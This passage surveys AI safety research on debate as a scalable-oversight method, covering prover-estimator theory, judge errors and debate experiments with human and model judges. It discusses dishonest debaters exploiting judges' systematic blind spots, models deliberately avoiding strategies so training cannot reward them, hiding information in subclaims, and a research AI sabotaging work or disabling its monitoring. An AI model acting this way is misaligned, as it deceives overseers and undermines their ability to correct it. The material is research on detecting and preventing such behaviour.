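Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the branching structure but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and in which direction.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
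2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers how they are related as well as how likely each one is. He can say, for instance, that exactly one is false.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new figures imply for the claim above. If Alice said his earlier probability was too low and the new figures imply a higher one, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they imply a lower one, she loses in proportion.
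5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level, the judge decides the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces Bob's new figures in the calculation.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so Bob loses more from an error exposed late in the debate than he saved by making it.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because at least two of three studies support it, and in fact all three do. There is one level of subclaims and *ρ* is 1.5, so the stakes are 0.44 for the opening answer, 0.67 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's verdict. Bob can admit that Alice is right or lie by giving her answer a probability of only 20%. If he lies, he can then rate the studies honestly or stay consistent with the lie by claiming a 20% chance that all three support the drug and an 80% chance that none does.

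| Bob's probabilities | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 20% for the answer, 100% for the studies | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 20% throughout | 0.09 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start. In the second row, he contradicts himself. In the third, he stays consistent until the judge looks at a study and finds that it supports the drug.

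Now suppose Alice is lying and uses the argument with 100 steps. Bob gives her answer a 0% chance of being right. He says that exactly one step is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the first two stages. She then has to pick a step and dispute his 99%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false step, and he would have lost 99 times out of 100.

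### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem shows that if Alice tells the truth and her argument meets certain conditions, her expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If Alice gives wrong answers, some Bob can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. An Alice who is right 70% of the time can therefore be limited to about 70% of what a truthful Alice with a suitable argument is guaranteed.

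The second part holds even if Alice's subclaims are too hard for either debater to solve, because Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot, on average, tell them apart from the truth. Bob can achieve this if he has somewhat more computing power than Alice.

"Somewhat more" computation can still be a lot in practice. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the argument with 100 steps would need several narrow levels instead of one wide one. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the margin, which has to be smaller than the honest reward. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, the honest reward is 1/4,096, so the inverse-square factor alone exceeds 16 million.

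The proof also does not provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that ordinary training would find him.

If training reaches the right equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. This is an average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

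### The arguments that stability excludes

The guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions. She must be able to correctly answer every subclaim she might put forward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that reaches a right answer by intuition but cannot break it into parts it understands. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

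Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 60 of 90 studies do, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If 15 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 60 has a 1-in-4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. The claim can therefore hold despite quite a lot of doubt about individual studies.

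An argument in which every one of 100 steps must hold is much more fragile. If one random step is false, each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 100. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the stakes are those of the drug example. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. When Alice disputes one, the judge confirms that the step is true and she gains 0.01, whereas she would have earned 0.44 if Bob had admitted that her answer was right. His lie is identical to the honest report he gave when Alice was using an obfuscated argument, so the two situations look the same under the protocol. Setting *ρ* to 100 would make honesty Bob's best choice again, but it would shrink Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000, which is a very weak training signal.

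The condition therefore excludes many mathematical proofs, as well as contracts in which one bad clause is enough to cause a loss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They defend the condition for much the same reasons that Chen and colleagues gave for robustness.

Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should push her to look for one. For a piece of software, she might supply overlapping tests so that no single test has to be conclusive. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safe failure, since instability never helps a false claim to win. It still limits where the method is useful, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

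The stability condition was also hard to get right. The original preprint's main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, uses the overall probabilities of the subclaims instead of their conditional probabilities.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

The theorem treats the judge's final verdict as the truth. Random mistakes do limited harm, because several people can answer the same question. When the error is systematic, people give the same wrong answer, so asking more of them does not help.

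In the debate over the total of about a million numbers, suppose the numbers are human ratings and people misjudge one in every 1,000 items, always in the same way. A test on random items would show 99.9% accuracy, but the list contains about 1,000 misjudged items, and a dishonest debater who can predict them needs only one. Alice overstates the total and puts the whole error into an item that people overrate by the same amount. Bob correctly traces the error to that item, but the judge overrates it and confirms Alice's number. A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice by leading the debate to an item that the judge will misjudge. If the verdicts serve as a training signal, models will learn to look for such items, which is a form of judge hacking.

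Stability gives little protection against items that people always misjudge, because it limits the damage only when every subclaim has a small chance of error.

Voudouris and co-authors argued in 2026 that systematic errors let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries might help. A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In the invented figures below, a million questions could come up in debates, each judge is wrong about 10,000 of them, and the jury decides by majority. In the last column, all the judges share a tenth of their errors and the rest are independent.

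| Judges | Expected questions the jury gets wrong, independent errors | Expected questions the jury gets wrong, one tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 300 | about 1,240 |
| 9 | about 0.01 | about 1,000 |

Nine judges whose errors are independent would probably leave a dishonest debater nothing to exploit. But if the judges share the same errors, a jury of any size would leave at least 1,000 errors to exploit, and a debater who can steer the discussion may need only one. The judges therefore need different blind spots, which is hard to arrange among people with similar educations or AI models trained on similar text.

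Irving outlined another approach in 2025, in which the protocol is designed to detect when it relies on judgements that people may get wrong. The approach assumes that people are right about most questions of a familiar kind. If a debate leads to questions that are too different from those, the protocol reports uncertainty. This avoids some wrong verdicts but leaves more questions unanswered. If the most valuable questions are all unfamiliar, a developer who uses the method will fall behind one who doesn't.

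### A few checks can make a judge worse

In a small experiment from April 2026, giving the judge a limited ability to check facts independently helped the dishonest side. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to invent three continents, with their politics and history, and to write 106 questions about them, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read the description of the continent and debated the question for three rounds. The judge saw only the debate. It was either the same model or an older one with 8 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size.

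The judge could also ask a fixed number of questions about whether the description supported a statement made in the debate. Another copy of the 70B model checked the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the last in the first row, which is based on only 39.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
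|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8B model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. For the 70B judge, about 60% of these reversals came from bad answers to its checks. In one case, the honest side said that a party paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the model answering the check returned "no" instead of "not addressed". The judge then trusted the honest side less. In about 80% of the 8B judge's reversals, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and treated the confirmation as support for that side's answer.

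The first kind of error is a fault in the checking model, and a better model might remove much of it. The second is closer to the theoretical problem. Unlike the halving debate, these debates did not narrow the disagreement down to the item being checked, so a judge could confirm a true statement and learn nothing about which answer was right. A few checks are useful only if the debate leads the judge to check statements that help decide between the answers.

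The results don't show that verification generally hurts. The 70B judge was right 98.1% of the time without any checks, so checks could raise its accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points but could lower it by much more. The experiment also had no judge-alone baseline, and the correct answers may have been easy to recognise from their wording. The dishonest debater was told only to argue as well as it could for a wrong answer, and it had not been trained to exploit the judge's checks.

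### What a safety case would need besides debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if a developer trained an AI system through debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results.

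The argument rests on four claims: training has made the system good at the debate game, being good at the game means being mostly honest, the system does not become much less honest once it is in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Debate theory mainly supports the second claim. For it to hold, Hilton and colleagues require good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, so both problems above would have to be solved, at least for the questions that come up in the system's work.

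The first claim depends on the training process. A theorem about the best strategy tells us little about a model that never tries that strategy. A model might also avoid it deliberately, so that training cannot reward it. Hilton and colleagues therefore call for "exploration guarantees", assurance that the model has tried a wide enough range of behaviour during training. The rules of debate don't provide this assurance.

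To support the third claim, they propose to keep training the system while it is in use, so that the developer can correct dishonesty that appears later. This only works if no single lapse does irreparable damage, so the fourth claim restricts where the system can be used. A system that is honest in 99% of 10,000 research tasks still gives about 100 dishonest answers. A company might cope with these if they are scattered false results that later work would expose, but it could not accept even one if the system were able to disable its own monitoring. The restriction on use also suits prover-estimator debate, which guarantees correct answers only on average.

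Even a working debate protocol would thus support only part of the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as a contribution to the theoretical side and say that the sketch still has many gaps. One gap they name is that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose. Alice can usually divide a claim in many valid ways, and the judge has no reason to object to the one she picks.

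### Is human judgement a sound base?

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky opened by arguing that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

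They disagree about whether the problem can be solved, but Irving is still concerned about the pace of AI development. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he said it had already passed. He can be optimistic about methods such as debate and still think researchers need more time to develop them.

Yudkowsky's pessimism is best supported by questions on which people cannot reliably correct their own mistakes. Philosophers have argued for centuries about ethics and about what counts as a rational decision, and they remain split into schools that are each confident in their own position. A person who has accepted a bad argument can be very hard to talk out of it. People may still make progress over time when left to themselves, but a debate between superhuman systems would put far more pressure on their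 judgement than any human argument does, and the systems would be rewarded for finding whatever persuades. Replacing the judge with a formal theory would not solve this if the theory is also wrong in places. For example, if a judge settled every physics question with Newton's laws, a dishonest debater would choose questions about particles near the speed of light, where those laws give wrong answers.

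The same example can also be used to defend Irving's side. Newton's laws are wrong in general, but engineers can rely on them because physicists know the range of speeds and sizes over which the laws have been tested. A judge who knows only Newton's laws could not settle a debate about relativity, but might still be able to tell whether a question falls outside that range and, if so, decline to answer it. Signs of a theory's limits can also appear before a better theory exists. By 1859, astronomers had measured a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws did not explain, more than fifty years before Einstein accounted for it. On this view, human judgement doesn't have to be right everywhere, as long as people can recognise roughly where it stops being reliable.

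The physics example supports Irving's side better than an example from ethics or philosophy would. Physicists found the limits of Newton's laws by measurement, though a physicist in 1800 would have had no reason to suspect them. Nobody has a comparable way to detect when moral or philosophical judgement stops being reliable. Some moral and philosophical questions may also have no factual answer for a debate to uncover, so people would have to choose one after reflection. Debate is more likely to work on technical questions, where an answer exists but takes a lot of work to find.

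Declining to answer might also leave users limited to an older theory when their AI systems have a better one. People can accept that if imperfect answers are good enough for what they need to do. It would be a serious weakness in a competition with someone whose systems act on the better theory without waiting for a human judge to understand it.

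## Experiments where the judge cannot see the evidence

To test debate on real judges, researchers need debaters with an advantage over the judge. In 2018 no AI system could argue usefully in ordinary language, let alone reason better than a person. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. The best-known experiments of the next six years did the same.

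### Six pixels of a digit

The first judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few of their bright pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, which picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them.

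Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debate test was easier in one way, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, and harder in another, because the honest program got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies. Irving and colleagues did not test a single program choosing pixels without an opponent, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent and how much from choosing pixels well.

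The liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could instead win whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest program's success fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies were mostly about eights and nines, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest program could reveal only bright pixels. It had no way to show that a 5 is missing part of the outline of an 8.

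Each program chose its moves by search rather than training, simulating 10,000 continuations per turn with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore comes close to the optimal play that the theory assumes.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, who debated whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per game, which was usually enough for the honest side to win. If Alice falsely described a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so he in effect conceded any claim he didn't challenge.

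### Two studies that found no gain

Experiments in ordinary language needed to hide more from the judge than a digit. Most researchers chose QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a reading test by Richard Pang and colleagues. People who had read a story of about 5,000 words, usually science fiction, wrote multiple-choice questions about it. Others answered them, either with 45 seconds to look at the story or with no time limit. On the hard questions, most of the hurried readers were wrong, but those with no time limit scored 89%. Debate experiments keep two of the four answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. The events are fictional, so general knowledge is little help to the judge.

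In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. A writer's bonus for persuading a judge was five times as large for a wrong answer as for a right one. The 194 judges could also open the story itself, but only for 90 seconds.

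The study compared judges who saw the story alone, the story with both writers' passages, and the story with the passages and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had both fooled hurried readers and seemed the most tempting to careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the passages helped but adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled.

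These writers had worked separately, so they had not responded to each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, selected the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed them up to five minutes for each judgement. After reading both rounds, these judges were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the passages, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the payments strongly discouraged guessing, judges with arguments were wrong 13.3% of the time and judges without them 13.7%.

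Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the failure. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. In one exchange from the study, the question was what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

1. The honest writer quotes the ship begging a passenger named Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The ship gives in when Kane threatens to kill everyone aboard. The writer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters.
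2. The dishonest writer quotes the same plea, and points out that the ship has several masters who want their captives intact. That, the writer argues, is typical of bounty hunters.
3. A new writer on the dishonest side accuses the honest argument of hiding the masters' bad intentions, and quotes a comparison of the passengers to snared rabbits.
4. A new writer on the honest side repeats that no bounty hunters appear, and quotes the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

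Both sides use the same genuine quotation. No quotation can show that the story has no bounty hunters, just as the honest program could not show a gap in the outline of a digit. But the dishonest side had a chance to quote a passage about bounty hunters and didn't, and a careful judge can treat that omission like Bob's unused pixel. A judge with access to the story could also search it for the word "bounty".

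### Skilled debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story. Their 19 participants served as both judges and debaters, and included 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team and six members of the research team. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, in the formats described in the first section.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even a perfect judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

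The judges did worse in consultancy than in debate, although they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, against 3.5% in debates). Which passages they saw mattered more than how much they saw. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that honest debaters failed to make good use of the available evidence, which happened in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

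When GPT-4 was the adviser, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so it seldom misled them as a lone consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, and only 74% when it defended the right one. It was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared earlier in the same session, compared with 3% in human debates.

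The human result is encouraging but not very reliable. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy format only in June, so the two conditions ran partly at different times and with different people. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although many sessions shared a story or a judge. The researchers ran partial checks for both problems.

### Model debaters and checked quotations

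A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that language models could act as the debaters. Both debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They argued for three rounds, and each could write up to 150 words per round, while a lone consultant could write up to 300. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Language models also judged the same kind of exchange.

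The table puts these results next to the earlier ones. All figures are the judge's accuracy.

| Experiment | Judge | No advice | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | not measured | 74% | 84% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | People | not measured | 80% | 78% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo advisers | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (expected) |
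| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo advisers | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% for people without advice comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. On a larger set of 400 questions, model judges again did better with debate than with consultancy or no advice.

Judges could question the advisers in half of the human sessions and read a finished transcript in the other half. Debate was equally accurate in both formats. Discarding verdicts on finished debates where the judge was less than 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Pooling six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, so many of the errors were not shared by all the judges. Some of that improvement may come from pooling over different transcripts, which would average out variation in the debaters' performance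 as well as the judges'.

Language models often invent quotations, and a judge without the story cannot recognise an invented one. Khan and colleagues therefore built a simple checking tool:

1. The instructions tell each debater to put a marker around anything it quotes from the story.
2. A program removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, and then looks for an exact match.
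3. The program labels the quotation "verified" if it finds one and "unverified" if it does not. It ignores quotations that have no marker.
4. The labels appear in the transcript, and the judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

Without this tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could only compare two accounts of a text it had never seen. When the researchers removed quotations and left only arguments, the model judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy.

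A verified label shows only that the words occur in the story. If a story contains the sentence "Kane denied that the ship was his," a debater could quote "the ship was his" and get the label. A debater could also quote a lying character, or a first impression that later proves wrong. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing context, but in consultancy the judge has to ask for it without knowing it exists. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

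### Why the later experiments succeeded

Checking that quotes are genuine does not explain the change from failure to success, because the freelance writers in the 2022 studies picked their passages by highlighting them in the story, so those quotes were genuine too. The amount of quoted text does not explain it either. Judges in the one-turn study received at most about 1,200 characters on average, while 3.5% of a typical story in the human debates is about 970 characters.

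More discussion is also a weak explanation. Human judges did no better when they could ask questions, and model judges reached their best accuracy after only one or two rounds of debate.

The studies used very different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who had the story and the passages that both writers had chosen, so the comparison group already had most of what a debate provides. The later experiments compared debate with a single adviser's selection of passages, or with no passages. All four studies are consistent with the explanation that debate helps mainly because two opposed readers find useful passages for the judge, and that their arguments about those passages help much less.

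That cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in the 2024 experiment were right 88% of the time without ever seeing the story, while judges in the two-turn study had the story in front of them and stayed below 75%. The later studies kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. When Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of their own material, they found some questions, such as ones about a story's mood, on which both answers were defensible. The later judges also had more practice, and the debaters may have been better. No experiment changed these factors one at a time.

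### Choosing the more persuasive argument

If developers used debate in training, they would reward models for winning. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether debaters that were better at winning would leave the judge better or worse informed. They made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by using best-of-*N*. In this method, the debater writes *N* arguments for its side (usually 4 to 16). Another model, which has not seen the story, reads each argument next to a stock reply in which the opponent only insists that it is right. The debater then uses the argument that makes that model most confident in the debater's answer.

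In an example from the paper, a debater has to show that the narrator of a story does not regard a swindler named Gorb as a hero. One candidate argument quotes the narrator's suspicion of a fraud and his curt goodbye, and the selecting model gives the debater's answer a probability of 99.98%. Another candidate includes a line in which the narrator admits that Gorb is clever, and the probability is 95.4%, so the debater uses the first. The procedure needs no answer key and works the same way for a debater arguing for the wrong answer.

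A tournament then ranked 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection. The researchers gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The right-answer rating was higher, and the gap was wider for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive models.

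A likely reason is that the story contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. Sixteen attempts give an honest debater a better chance of finding the decisive passage, while a dishonest debater may have no such passage. The transcripts fit this explanation, since stronger debaters used longer verified quotations and fewer invented ones. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to the mistake.

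In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate. Wrong consultants gained more from it than right ones, perhaps because models trained to be helpful and honest start out bad at defending falsehoods and have more room to improve. But part of the decline is arithmetic, because the model judge believed its consultant about 90% of the time, as Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk. Half of the consultants in these tests are wrong, so a judge who agrees with 90% of them can be at most 60% accurate, even if every consultant it rejects is wrong. As consultants become more convincing, the judge's accuracy has to approach 50%. This doesn't happen in debate, because the judge has to choose between two opposing sides. The decline is therefore good evidence that a lone persuasive adviser is dangerous to a gullible judge, but weaker evidence that one is dangerous to a sceptical judge. A follow-up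 led by Samuel Arnesen, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and still found the gain for debate.

The rise in accuracy under debate should be interpreted with caution. Persuasiveness depended more on the underlying language model than on the amount of selection, and a model that argues better probably reads better too, which may explain part of the rise. People and models also differed in what persuaded them. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the ratings predicted, but they did about equally well with those two, whose ratings were 139 points apart. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also mild pressure compared with training, in which a model can try millions of arguments and learn from each verdict.

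### What happens when the judge can read the passage

These gains may come mostly from opponents revealing text the judge cannot see. If the judge can read a whole proof but cannot follow it, there is no hidden text to reveal, so debate would help only if the arguments improved the judge's reasoning.

Khan and colleagues came close to separating these effects when they varied what the debaters could send to a model judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because prose gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because arguments are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models. They did not run this comparison with human judges, but 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.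 Parrish and colleagues had already found that people did best with passages and no arguments.

The judge's reasoning still mattered, because the passages the two sides quote can support different answers and the judge has to weigh them. Given debates on the same questions, people were right 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became markedly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. If debate made up for a judge's weak reasoning, the extra rounds should have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo.

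Revealing hidden text is useful in itself when there is too much evidence for anyone to read, such as a company's email archive or a large scientific literature. The judge still needs some way to confirm that a document is real. Some questions also depend on knowledge that a model absorbed in training and cannot quote from any source.

Debate loses its advantage in these experiments once the judge can read the story. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it read the text, compared with 76% when it judged debates without it. Before choosing hidden stories, Khan and colleagues had tried debate on ten standard question sets, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge and nothing hidden. The judge did worse after a debate than when it answered directly or reasoned step by step, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debates between copies of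 GPT-4 also did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Anthropic's Claude 2. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments and recommended trying again with better models. Kenton and colleagues did so later in 2024, on a wider range of tasks.

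## Experiments where the judge sees the whole task

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions. In six of them, the judge could see the whole task. For every question, the judge chose between one right answer and one wrong answer.

| What the judge sees | Question sets |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the source text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation as the hidden text |
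| Everything | MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanation, GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as answers), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) |
| Everything, including an image | MMMU (college-level questions about pictures and diagrams) |

The debaters were two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. They argued for three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote four arguments and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The judges, roughly from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

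On the hidden-text questions, every judge except Gemma did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, which extends the earlier result on stories to two more datasets. But all four judges did best when they read the text themselves, even compared with judging a debate between two stronger models.

Debate also beat consultancy on the text questions where the judge could see everything. Against the judge-alone baseline, the results were mixed:

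| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was not a weak judge. The informative cases are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which show a small benefit or none, and one *p*-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence.

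Changing the format made little difference. One round worked as well as three, and picking the best of four arguments did not noticeably help the judge. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict either changed nothing or lowered its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on hidden-text questions but had much less effect when the judge could see everything.

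The team also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which give a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion such as "Fae is not herbivorous" follows. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error, even though the honest debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, and in six of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to defend a different reading.

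### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who always trusts consultants with assigned sides scores 50%, although the same model answered 84% of the visible-text questions correctly when asked directly. Assigning sides discards most of the information in the model's own answers, so a method that beats consultancy may still be less accurate than asking the model directly.

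Roger made this objection in *Open consultancy*. He describes ordinary consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so debate should almost always beat it. Assigning sides can also discourage useful work. Suppose the only way to decide whether a mathematical statement is true is a long calculation. A model that must defend an assigned side has no reason to start, because half the time the result will contradict that side. If the model may choose its side instead, it does best by finishing the calculation and then arguing for whatever it found.

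Letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for also brings the comparison closer to current practice. RLHF trains a model to give and justify answers that raters like, which is nearly open consultancy. Developers considering debate need to know whether it improves on that.

There is still a case for assigning sides. The design simulates a bad outcome of RLHF, in which raters could not tell right answers from wrong ones and the model learned to argue equally well for both. Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with hidden stories, also pointed out that if the wrong answer is easier to defend, a scheming model that chooses its own side can pick it every time, while random assignment makes the model defend the right answer half the time. Roger already allows for this in the post, but notes that anyone who knew they were in that situation could toss a coin and do equally well without the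 model.

Assigned consultancy is therefore a stress test of how easily one adviser can mislead a judge. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for deciding whether an opponent is worth adding.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate without running any new exchanges. They kept only the consultancies where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In the debates, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one who had chosen its side.

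With an opponent present, judges caught far more of the model's wrong choices and accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. Because the model was usually right, overall accuracy was no higher with debate. On hidden-text questions, judges scored higher with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. In these results, debate looks better if accepting wrong answers is the main danger, but not if the only goal is to get the most answers right.

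In the discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger said he was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so it cannot reveal errors the model doesn't know it is making. His comments also prompted the team to look for bugs and correct some results. Roger had predicted, with 70% confidence, that open consultancy would beat debate on the hidden stories once developers trained the consultant to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not train the consultant, so their data do not test this prediction.

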